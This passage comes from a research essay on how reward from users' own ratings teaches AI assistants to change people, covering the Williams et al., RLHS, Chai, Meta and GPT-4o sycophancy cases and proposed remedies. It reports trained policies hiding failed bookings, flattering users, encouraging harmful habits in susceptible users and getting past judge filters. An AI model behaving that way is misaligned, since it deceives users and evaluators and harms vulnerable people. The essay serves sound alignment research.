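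But too much suspicion can cause overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, which has a true value of 1, but the evaluator values the short log at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly has a true average value of −2.5, and she values it the same, so training favours it. The assistant then attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the attempt shows that it isn't hiding anything.

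Lang and colleagues compare two policies in the case where what happened fully determines the log. One maximizes average G_obs but not average G, and the other maximizes average G but not average G_obs. They prove that, compared with the second policy, the first must show at least one of these two failures, deceptive inflation or overjustification.

The evaluator in this model meets the fresh-draw condition. Her beliefs about what a short log means never change, and Lang and colleagues describe her as "stateless". Training rewards the hidden error without changing how she judges. A returning annotator could do better, because her suspicion might rise above 5/6 after she discovered a few hidden failures. A developer who uses new annotators can get some of this benefit by warning them about known tricks, or can include the missing error messages in the log.

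### Judges made of fixed weights

A language-model judge with fixed weights and no memory of earlier logs starts each log in the same state, so it meets the fresh-draw condition more reliably than human raters do.

A transcript can still influence an outside evaluator that scores it. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested this by adding persuasive language to solutions of maths problems and asking language models to score their correctness. The models gave inflated scores to solutions that were no more correct than before. A policy trained against such a judge could learn which phrases raise its scores.

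The risk increases if the policy can reply to its judge. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini first choose between two responses and then face a challenge to their choice. The challenge expresses doubt, says that experts disagree, or offers reasons for the other response. A judge may change its verdict because it gives way to any objection, so the tests also include challenges that name a response regardless of which one the judge chose. A developer can avoid this influence by using the first verdict and never showing the judge a reply to it.

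A judge that runs on another company's servers may also change without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes detecting this by having the judge regularly score a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Because the items and labels never change, any shift in the scores must come from the judge. This would reveal a software update, but not a weakness the judge had from the start.

### Misleading the evaluator and changing the person

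A policy can mislead an outside evaluator or change the person in the conversation, and either can happen without the other. If an assistant hides a failed installation from the log, the evaluator scores it too highly, but the user may notice the failure when she first needs the software. If the assistant adds an empty compliment to candid advice, the user may be elated even though the evaluator scores the advice correctly.

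When a policy misleads an evaluator, the immediate harm is a false score. Training then reinforces the behavior that earned that score, so later users get more hidden errors and invented evidence. The evaluator may also believe something false about a stranger's conversation, but she is unlikely to act on it. The developer can give the same log to someone with more time, the full passage or better tests, then correct the score and retrain the policy.

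When a policy changes a participant, the change stays with her after the conversation. The woman with the café plan may resign from her job because she is sure the plan will succeed, and correcting the score afterwards doesn't change what she believes.

The same text can also do both kinds of harm. An invented statistic that persuades annotators will probably persuade many users too, since both have little time to check it. Assigning a new annotator to every log doesn't prevent this, because each one may believe the statistic for the same reasons. If the developer later discovers that the statistic was false, retraining can stop the assistant from repeating it, but people who have already acted on it will still face the consequences.

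## Which kind is a reward model trained on participants' ratings?

A reward model takes only text as input and gives the same transcript the same score regardless of anyone's mental state, so its score is a transcript-dependent reward. But if the developer trained it on participants' ratings, each rating depended on the mental state of a participant who had just finished a conversation. The reward model learns the average effect of those mental states as if it were a property of the text.

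### Averaging over moods

Suppose many people rate the same transcript h. A fraction P(m | h) of them are in mental state m when they rate, and they give it R(h, m). The reward model has to give h a single number, g(h). If training minimises the squared difference between that number and the ratings, the quantity to minimise is

Σₘ P(m | h) (g(h) − R(h, m))²,

which is smallest when

g(h) = Σₘ P(m | h) R(h, m).

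g(h) is the average rating of h over the mental states of the people who rate it. The usual training formula for yes-or-no data gives the same result if a thumbs up counts as 1 and a thumbs down as 0. g(h) is then the share of raters who would press thumbs up.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the squared-error result for any "hidden context", meaning information that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Its examples include the annotator's identity and the day of the week, and a participant's mood also fits the definition.

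Suppose a developer fits a reward model perfectly to ratings from many people who react as Maya does. The model gives 6.3 to the candid message, 7.5 to the candid message with an idle compliment and 8.4 to flattery, matching Maya's expected ratings. So it adds 1.2 points for the compliment, which raters give only because they are elated, even though the model has no information about anyone's mood.

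The same holds for whole policies. The average of g(h) over the transcripts that a policy produces equals the average of the participants' own ratings, so the same policies score best on both. A policy affects how often each transcript occurs, but its messages depend only on h, so the people who end up with a given transcript have the same mix of mental states whichever policy produced it. This assumes that the people come from the same population and react as they did before.

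If the assistant's candid message stays the same, making Maya elated raises her own rating from 6 to 9 but leaves the reward model's score at 6.3. So the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on her mood, at least if the reward model's only input is the assistant's message. But flattery is the only optimal message and it elates her, so there is an incentive for influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition. Everitt and colleagues required their click model to predict the original person's judgement, which a reward model doesn't do if it is fitted to the ratings of people whom the messages have already changed.

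Any mental-state-dependent reward can be averaged in this way, so using a score computed only from text doesn't by itself remove the reward for changing people. The two kinds of reward differ in that Maya's rating of a text changes when her mental state does, whereas a reward model's score for that text changes only when someone retrains the model.

### Choices between two responses

The averaging formula applies when people rate one response at a time. Many reward models instead learn from choices between two responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that these models rank responses by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random rater, in whatever state they are in, prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

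In one of their examples, 60% of people value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and option c is worth 2 to everyone. Option a has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and most people prefer it to either of the others. But b has the highest Borda count, at 0.60 against 0.57 for a, because 90% of people prefer b to c and only 60% prefer a to c.

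The Borda count tends to give very high and very low values less weight than an average does. If a message delights a few people and leaves the rest indifferent, a reward model trained on choices will usually reward it less than one trained on ratings would. It will also tend to penalise a message less for badly hurting a few people. Hearts and thumbs on single responses are ratings, so the averaging formula applies to them.

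Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose training a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that something outside the text affects people's judgements. They tried this on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version, the text accounted for 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when they used each kind of judgement separately. With participants' ratings, a low figure would show that hidden factors matter, but not whether the conversation had changed people or they had differed from the start.

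### Frozen and refitted reward models

A developer can train the reward model once and freeze it, or refit it at intervals on new ratings. Suppose that after the first fit, Maya and people like her grow used to praise. The idle compliment now elates them no more often than candour does, and flattery works half as often as before.

| Message | Chance of elation at the first fit | Chance now | Frozen model's score | Refitted model's score |
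|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: candid | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| C: candid, with an idle compliment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| B: flattery | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The frozen model still adds 1.2 points for the compliment, though the compliment no longer affects anyone. Refitting the model removes that bonus, which cuts flattery's advantage over candour from 2.1 points to 0.9.

Refitting also rewards new ways of changing people. Suppose the policy produces a new form of flattery that elates people more often than any other message. The frozen model was trained without ratings of this flattery, so it can score it only by its resemblance to older messages. Once people have rated the flattery and the developer has refitted the model, the flattery gets the highest score. Refitting therefore restores the incentives that participants' own ratings would create, though only after each refit.

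*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes how to refit a reward model during training. At a fixed interval, such as every few hundred training steps, the developer samples responses from the latest policy, collects new grades for them, trains the reward model further on those grades and then resumes training the policy. Here the grades come from another AI model, called the expert. Every refit moves the reward model towards the same standard as long as the expert doesn't change. But if users supply the grades, their standard can change between refits, partly because the previous version of the policy affected them.

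For example, a month of praise might leave people wanting more of it. They would then rate praise more highly than before, and the next version, trained on those ratings, would praise them more. This could happen even if no round of training rewarded the policy for its effect on later rounds. Williams and colleagues collect new thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in every round of training, and Cursor does something similar with real users' interactions in a five-hour cycle.

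Freezing the reward model prevents this cycle, but ratings from people whom an earlier assistant had elated still include the effect of that elation.

### Chai's engagement model

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on users' behaviour in the app, using a dataset of 50 million partial conversations. The models predicted whether a user would keep talking after a reply, ask for a different version of it or give it a high star rating. The chatbot usually drafted four replies and sent the one that scored highest, so the reward model changed what users saw without any reinforcement learning.

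The table shows the results of a thirty-day test on new users, compared with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The advantage in retention grew over the thirty days. Users may have become attached to the chatbot, but the gap could also have widened without any change in their feelings, if slightly fewer people quit each day. Irvine and colleagues measured only behaviour, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

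They did find that an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, and a delay of two seconds by 6%. A log of the messages alone wouldn't show why those users left sooner. The reward models stayed fixed during each test, but the team planned to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations.

### Meta's predicted hearts

Meta's heart predictor takes as input the new response and up to ten turns of history. Han and colleagues tested it on conversations later than its training data, and it distinguished responses with hearts from those without fairly well (0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when that version went live.

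The reward model still predicted users' hearts fairly well after the team trained policies against it. Its average score rose by 18% for the policy with a small weight on hearts and by 33% for the one with a larger weight. Hearts from live users rose by less for both policies, but the margins of error were wide enough to account for the difference. Users were evidently still responding to the kinds of text that had earned hearts before.

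But the policies also learned to say goodbye too often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the larger one. Both policies asked about half as many follow-up questions, and in one case a policy answered a greeting with a farewell.

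Someone may put a heart on a goodbye because she is already pleased with the conversation. A perfectly fitted model would take the rest of the conversation into account and give a low score to a goodbye that follows a greeting. Meta's model apparently scored goodbyes too high because they tended to appear when users were already in a good mood. Han and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that feedback late in a conversation may be a reaction to earlier messages or to the user's own prompts.

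Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The trained policies were more cheerful, which may have improved people's moods or suited tastes they already had. The team didn't measure moods or beliefs. It also found that the predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so a user who wrongly believed an answer could have given it a heart without the reward model detecting the error.

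Nie and colleagues gave several reasons for not using reward models trained on users' ratings as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the models favoured long answers over questions. Thumbs up also clustered at the ends of conversations, where flattery and pleasantries are common. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings well by recognising the use.

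The team's fourth reason, the most relevant to mental states, is that the models relied too heavily on the sentiment of earlier turns and too little on the quality of the latest response. If a user already sounds happy, a thumbs up is more likely whatever the assistant writes next, so a model can predict ratings well by estimating the user's mood. In a live conversation, the policy could then raise its later scores by making the user sound happier.

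### ChatGPT's thumbs

OpenAI hasn't explained how it turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward for the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. Users hadn't yet rated the responses that GPT-4o wrote during training, so the reward presumably came from a second model that predicted how users would rate them. OpenAI doesn't say whether it retrained any such model as GPT-4o changed.

The live test before launch used some of the same information as the training. In such tests, OpenAI measures thumbs up and down, preferences between responses, and how much people use the model. If flattery raised ratings during training, it would probably raise them in the test too. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. After the launch, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, then withdrew the update.

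OpenAI's account describes what the model wrote and how users responded, but reports no measurements of users' beliefs or moods. The company came closest to discussing changes in users in its first statement, where it said it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". That could mean that users change, or only that they notice the flattery after a while.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, and to give more weight to expert testers. Its longer account doesn't list removing thumbs data from training among the changes. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, said that using any thumbs-up data is risky because he doesn't think anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong.

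### Claude's thumbs

In the thumbs ratings from Claude users that Sharma and colleagues analysed, conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the assistant received a thumbs up more often than average. If the false beliefs were among the reasons for those ratings, a reward model trained on them would favour the misleading text. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate reply. Conversations in which users had acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it received a thumbs up much less often, so the ratings can also penalise harm that a user has recognised.

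The team tested Anthropic's own reward model on 360 invented prompts chosen to invite disempowering replies. They had Claude write 32 responses to each prompt and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting more strongly barely changed the share of disempowering responses. The reward model therefore favored such responses less than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest.

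## What do models learn when trained on participants' feedback?

Williams and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on this question, with language models playing the participants. Policies trained on these simulated users' feedback learned to encourage addictions, lie about bookings and nudge users into risky habits. But only one of the four settings rewarded the policy for changing the user who rated it.

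### Training on simulated thumbs

The policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The policy held new conversations with simulated users, normally 160 in each setting.
2. Another language model put itself in the user's place and rated each of the policy's messages from 1 to 10.
3. The sixteenth of the conversations with the highest average ratings counted as thumbs up, and the lowest sixteenth as thumbs down.
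4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) made the messages with a thumbs up more likely and those with a thumbs down less likely.

KTO suits users' feedback because it needs only a good or bad label for each response, whereas many other methods need two responses to the same prompt. Real users give thumbs sparingly, but the simulated users were bad at this, so the team ranked conversations. A thumbs up therefore meant only that a conversation had scored better than most others in its round.

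The team repeated these rounds until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, then became more extreme. An earlier version of the experiment used a different algorithm, which trained only on the best conversations. It gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

### What each setting rewards

The four settings cover 28 topics, including gambling and flight booking. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 starting prompts for them.

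| Setting | Topics | Starting prompts | Turns | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 12 | 76,800 | 1 | To encourage harmful habits the user wants to continue |
| Politics | 4 | 12,800 | 1 | To agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |
| Booking | 4 | 12,800 | 2 | To hide failed bookings or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | 8 | 25,600 | 2 | To leave out the risks of a harmful act |

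In the therapy and politics settings, the policy earns high ratings by catering to what the user already wants. For example, the rating model was told on one therapy topic that the user would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and in the politics setting that the user prefers responses that match their ideology. The policy can't change these instructions, and the conversation ends after one message, so it gains by working out what the user wants to hear rather than by changing what they want. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked for reassurance about selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained policy called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid getting caught.

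The booking setting rewards the policy for giving the user a false belief. The booking system always returns an error that the user can't see, and the rating model is told that the user dislikes errors. The policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried to book, or to question whether the user should go. An outside judge who saw only the messages would be misled in the same way, so this setting tests the effect of hidden information, whoever the rater is.

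Only the advice setting rewards the policy for moving the user towards an act that raises later ratings. The simulated user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. After the policy's first message, another language model estimates how likely the user is to do it, and the program uses that estimate to decide at random whether they do. If they do, the user learns that they enjoyed it and describes the experience to the policy. The policy answers, and the rating model scores that answer too. The rating model is told that the user is emotional and rates according to how they feel.

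Suppose a candid first message gets a 6 and leaves a 20% chance that the user tries smoking and enjoys it, while one that omits the risks gets a 5.5 and leaves an 80% chance. The assistant's next message gets an 8 if that happens and a 5 otherwise. The average rating over the two messages is (6 + 5.6)/2 = 5.8 if the first is candid and (5.5 + 7.4)/2 = 6.45 if it omits the risks. The user likes the misleading message less, but it leads to a higher average because it makes them more likely to smoke and so to rate the next message highly.

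These numbers are invented, but the trained policy did make users much more likely to take the harmful action. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because harmful acts consistently led to better ratings. The set-up also doesn't show how much of the policy's behaviour came from this delayed reward, since users may just have liked encouragement in the first message. To separate these two explanations, the team could rerun the training with users whose mood stays the same whether or not they act.

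### Targeting 2% of users

In the first therapy experiments, every user wanted the chatbot to approve of their harmful habit. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they mixed in users who wanted the chatbot to discourage it. The policy's input included notes on each user's character, which described those who wanted approval as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

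Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage harm when talking to them and to behave appropriately with everyone else. When given two prompts that differed only in the user's character, a trained policy gave harmful advice in one case and sound advice in the other.

In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes didn't mention gullibility and differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy still learned the harmful behaviour, and did so faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful.

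In another follow-up, susceptible and non-susceptible users opened with the same messages, so the policy could distinguish them only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with non-susceptible users. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on how common susceptible users are.

Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 3, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. Encouragement then has the higher expected rating when the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If half of all users are susceptible, any evidence that a particular user is susceptible is enough to favor encouragement. If only 2% are, the evidence must be more than 49 times as likely to come from a susceptible user as from anyone else. A note about the user's character can be that strong, but an ambiguous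 reply usually isn't.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety data into every round. These data contain pairs of responses in which people had marked one as better. Even at 75% of the training data, the safety data reduced the harm only slightly.

The team also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. They tried a general instruction, a long list of principles, and a harm score from 1 to 5 with a cut-off at 2. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

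In the booking setting, filtering stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking. In one example, a user planning a trip to Bali had mentioned a worry about monkeys at the temples. When the flight search failed, a policy trained with the filter planned to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys, without mentioning the error. The judge could see the failed search and had been told that hiding errors was deceptive, but it often missed this subtler steering.

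Filtering failed differently in the therapy and politics settings. The judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the policy still learned to produce them from the borderline conversations that remained. This may be because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were relative. If a slightly encouraging message repeatedly scores better than a neutral one, training can push the policy toward messages more encouraging than any in the filtered data.

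### Checks that missed the harm

The team then gave the trained policies three public tests. The first checks whether the model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. The second checks whether its feedback on a poem, argument or solution becomes kinder when the user claims to like the work. The third measures how often the model completes sentences in a toxic way.

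Training on users' feedback often had little effect on these scores. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy scored the same as the original model. The test prompts contain no sign that the user is susceptible, so they don't trigger the behaviour. Adding safety data improved the policy's test scores but didn't make it much less harmful in therapy conversations.

Asking a policy to explain itself didn't help much either. Williams and colleagues told one therapy policy to write out its reasons before each reply, though it had not done this in training. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme case, they wrote in the prompt that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, and the policy still recommended it in 19 of 20 attempts. These explanations are weak evidence that the policy intended to manipulate anyone, because the instructions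 pushed it to keep questioning its motives and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

### How far the results extend

Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are small by current standards. The conversations were very short. When the team tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly beyond the level at one or two turns. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about influence that builds up slowly, such as winning someone's trust.

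Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter even if most people don't behave like the simulated users, because a policy can learn to target the small minority who do. The argument is convincing for tastes, since some people surely want a chatbot to approve of their bad habits. It is weaker for the advice setting, where the policy would have to find people who give higher ratings after doing something harmful. The team thinks this is possible but tested targeting only in the therapy setting.

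### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated user's mood as the reward to make a model more empathetic. The simulated user has a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each message from the model, the simulation estimates the user's emotional reaction, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes a reply that reflects the new mood. The conversation lasts at most ten turns and ends early if the score falls to 0. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

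The user's earlier moods don't affect the reward unless they end the conversation. If the user's score goes from 50 down to 20 and then up to 90, the policy gets a reward of 0.9. If it rises steadily from 50 to 80, the policy gets only 0.8. So this reward, too, could encourage a policy to upset someone first, though the researchers don't report that their policy did this.

The best trained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had an average final emotion score of 79.2 out of 100, up from 13.3 before training. The share of conversations that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, while its score on a maths test fell only from 77.8 to 76.6. But DeepSeek-V3 normally played the user in both training and this emotion test. The improvement therefore shows that the model learned to raise that simulator's emotion score, and the model may not work as well with people.

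The policy used more praise and expressed deep empathy more often, while advice remained rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. That may be right for someone who wants comfort, and when the best version did give advice, it improved users' moods more than the original model's advice had. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the user's problem gets solved, so the policy could be rewarded for making someone in debt feel better without helping them deal with the debt.

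The results also depended on how receptive the simulated user was. A more reserved version accepted the policy's approach 33.1% of the time, and the ordinary one 52.4%. The best method scored only 66.4 on the standard test when trained with the reserved user. When the policy didn't write out its reasoning before each reply, it scored 61.7 with the ordinary user and 19.8 with the reserved one.

Unlike a person's rating, the emotion score is not affected by any real person's mood, because a fixed model computes it from the conversation and the user's description. The same is true of the ratings in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

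### Recommenders that change preferences

The effect on users is easier to measure in the recommender simulations by Carroll and colleagues, because the researchers knew each simulated user's preferences at every step. They represented a preference as a direction on a circle, and users started near 130°. Users whose preferences moved towards 80° or, especially, 270° chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

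The team compared a recommender that considered only the next choice with one trained by reinforcement learning to increase engagement over the whole interaction. They scored the items users chose against the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
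|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole interaction | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Whole interaction, rewarded on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender raised engagement by planning ahead, but users would have valued the items less by their original preferences. It had moved users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Its reward increased because the users changed, an effect that the therapy and politics experiments couldn't test.

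The last recommender was rewarded equally for all three scores. It kept users closer to their initial preferences but reduced engagement by about 30%. A version trained on simulated users, whose behaviour the team estimated from past choices, did almost as well. Its three true scores totalled 15.52, compared with 16.05 for the version trained on the original users.

The team chose conditions in which a recommender would benefit from changing people, so the results show that reinforcement learning can find such a strategy when one exists, but not how often one exists.

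### Studies with real people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether training with simulated users transfers to real ones. They trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user, and had 283 people compare the results. One simulated user was an ordinary language model told to play a person, and the other was trained on real users' messages to chatbots.

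The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned higher rewards during training, but people preferred it to the original assistant 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58.1% of comparisons with the original. Williams and colleagues and the RLVER team both used role-playing models, so their policies may also have learned tricks that work mainly on simulators. A policy trained on real people's feedback could learn different tricks that might work better.

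Suh and colleagues used language-model judges to supply the reward, so their study doesn't test what a policy learns from participants' ratings. The study measured which assistant people preferred but not whether the conversations changed their beliefs or moods.

Other studies did measure changes in people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes training models to persuade, including with a reward model that selects the most persuasive of several replies. This training could substantially increase the models' effect on people's attitudes, measured against a control group. Rewarding persuasion can therefore make a model better at changing real people's attitudes, but the developers didn't reward these models for participants' satisfaction.

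Training on preferences between responses may have a different effect. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a model trained on persuasive examples changed people's attitudes more than one trained only on conspiracy material (0.178 against 0.103, an effect size of 0.30). The study also used a form of preference training, but didn't confirm its other predictions. The paper suggests that learning which of two responses is preferable may not directly make a model more persuasive. The effects also depended on people's initial attitudes, so an average could hide a large effect on some people.

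### Changing only the source of the reward

A decisive experiment would train two copies of the same policy with the same algorithm, tasks and number of ratings. Researchers would randomly assign people from the same population to talk to one copy or the other. One copy would learn from the participants' ratings, and the other from ratings by outside annotators who answered the same question about each conversation.

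The annotators would have to know what the participant wanted and whether the help worked, and their ratings would have to be as reliable as the participants'. Researchers would also have to hide any later replies that revealed the participant's mood.

Tastes are harder to keep equal, because participants can reveal theirs to the copy of the model they are rating. Researchers could give everyone a questionnaire beforehand and match each participant with annotators who have similar tastes. Flattering a participant who already likes flattery would then get higher ratings from both the participant and the annotators. The main remaining difference would be that the conversation had affected the participants.

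After training, new participants would talk to both policies and report their beliefs, confidence and mood before and after each conversation. If the policy trained on participants' ratings changed people more, and separately manipulating those states also raised ratings, that would be evidence that the reward had taught the policy to change people. If it got higher ratings without changing people more, it would probably have learned to suit their existing tastes.

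Low-stakes tasks, such as choosing a hotel or answering quiz questions, would avoid most of the ethical problems of experimenting with therapy or drug advice, but they would still require many people. Training each policy for ten rounds of 160 conversations would take 1,600 conversations, before any testing, and a policy might need longer conversations or more rounds to learn to influence people gradually.

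## How can the person's state be taken out of the reward?

A policy gains from changing a person when its message alters her mental state, the altered state raises her rating, and training credits the message for the higher rating. A developer can interrupt this by asking someone else for the rating, asking her at a different time, or changing what training credits. Some proposals instead compare the policy's effect with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

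### Asking someone else

The most direct remedy is to have an outside annotator or a language-model judge score the transcript. The person's mental state then has no effect on the score, as long as the evaluator is fixed and the developer hides the replies that came after the message being scored. The evaluator also needs to know what the person wanted and whether the help worked.

The policy can still exploit evaluators' weaknesses, as Wen and colleagues' programming model and Williams and colleagues' filtered booking policy did. The developer also loses information that only the participant has. As a compromise, the developer can ask her a factual question, such as whether the printer now prints, and pass her answer to the annotator without her rating. Her mood affects a factual answer less than a rating, but a false belief can still make the answer wrong. For example, someone who wrongly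 thinks her hotel is quiet will report that the assistant found her a quiet hotel.

### Waiting for the outcome

If she answers after a night in the hotel, she will know better. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating is partly a prediction, and that an assistant can raise it by making the prediction too optimistic. They therefore show the rater the outcome first. Letting people suffer real bad outcomes would be slow and sometimes unethical, so their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates the outcomes:

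1. A simulated customer asks a shop assistant about three products whose features only the assistant can see.
2. The customer buys one of them or nothing.
3. A language model reveals whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement.
4. The customer judges the service, and training uses that judgement.

Let s be the state of the world, such as whether a television really has 8K resolution, and m the customer's mental state after the conversation. Let V(s, m) be the value she can then expect. An immediate rating averages V over what she believes about s, which the assistant has influenced. A hindsight rating averages V over the simulator's forecast of s. V still depends on m, because her mental state determines what she buys. The method depends on the simulator making its forecast without reading the conversation. The forecast may still be wrong, but the assistant can't bias it in its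 own favor.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, one on immediate judgements and one on hindsight judgements. A larger language model played the customer and gave both kinds of judgement. Then 200 people, each with a requirement to meet, shopped with one of the two versions. They rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. "True utility" in the table is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

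| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to choose the assistant that served people better. But the task suited the method, because each person had a clear requirement and one fact determined whether the product met it. The café plan is harder because its outcome might take years and depend on hundreds of later decisions. The team acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of consequences.

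People who didn't buy anything learned nothing more before their second rating. If training works the same way, an assistant could avoid bad hindsight ratings by talking customers out of buying.

More basically, an outcome corrects only the beliefs it contradicts. Bob the conspiracy theorist will approve of his conversion just as warmly next month. Carroll and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the DR-MDP, point out that the intuitive argument for retrospective rating, that people often refine their judgements over time, leaves out the assistant's influence on the refined judgement.

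### Judging the future by the current standard

Another approach is to evaluate each plan by the standard that the person holds before the plan affects her. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, call this *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function, and credit the idea to Schmidhuber. At step k, an ordinary system plans to maximise Σ R(sₜ; θₜ), which scores each future state sₜ by the standard θₜ in force at that time. The alternative is

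Σₜ R(sₜ; θₖ), summed over t > k,

which scores all of those states by the present standard θₖ. Unlike a reward frozen at the start, the standard is updated at every step, so when the person changes her mind the assistant's next choice follows her new view.

Suppose the woman with the café plan starts out doubtful and wants to hear about risks. If the assistant plans to convince her with flattery, her later approval won't raise the plan's score, because the plan is scored by the standard she holds while doubtful. If she becomes convinced anyway, perhaps after talking to a friend, the assistant will judge its next message by the standard she holds then.

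The result depends on what the system assumes about its own future choices. One version predicts that its later messages will follow her later standard, so it can gain by keeping that standard from changing. It might withhold evidence that would make her abandon the café, because its later messages would then stop serving her present goal. The other version plans as though her present standard will govern every later choice, so it doesn't have that reason to interfere. In Everitt and colleagues' grid of rocks and diamonds, the first version avoids the user who would correct its settings and keeps collecting rocks, while the second doesn't avoid the correction and collects diamonds as intended.

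The second version has no reason to influence the standard only if the standard is "private", meaning that it can't directly affect the rest of the world. A setting in a computer program might be private, but a person's way of judging things also shapes what she writes and does. If convincing her leads her to open the café, and her doubtful self would value an open café, the assistant can gain by convincing her even though only her old standard is used for scoring. Derek the poet's case was similar.

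### Removing the credit for her mood

Farquhar and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, deal with such routes by removing them from the calculation. Their *path-specific objective* counts the effects of an action on the reward except those that pass through a part of the world that the designers have marked as delicate. For a conversation, let a be the message under consideration, ā a default message, and M_ā the mental state that would have followed the default. Apart from a constant, the objective is

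J(a) = E[U(a, M_ā)],

where U is the total reward. The calculation combines the words of a with the mental state that ā would have produced. In a longer conversation, it does this for every later turn too, assuming some policy for the assistant's later messages.

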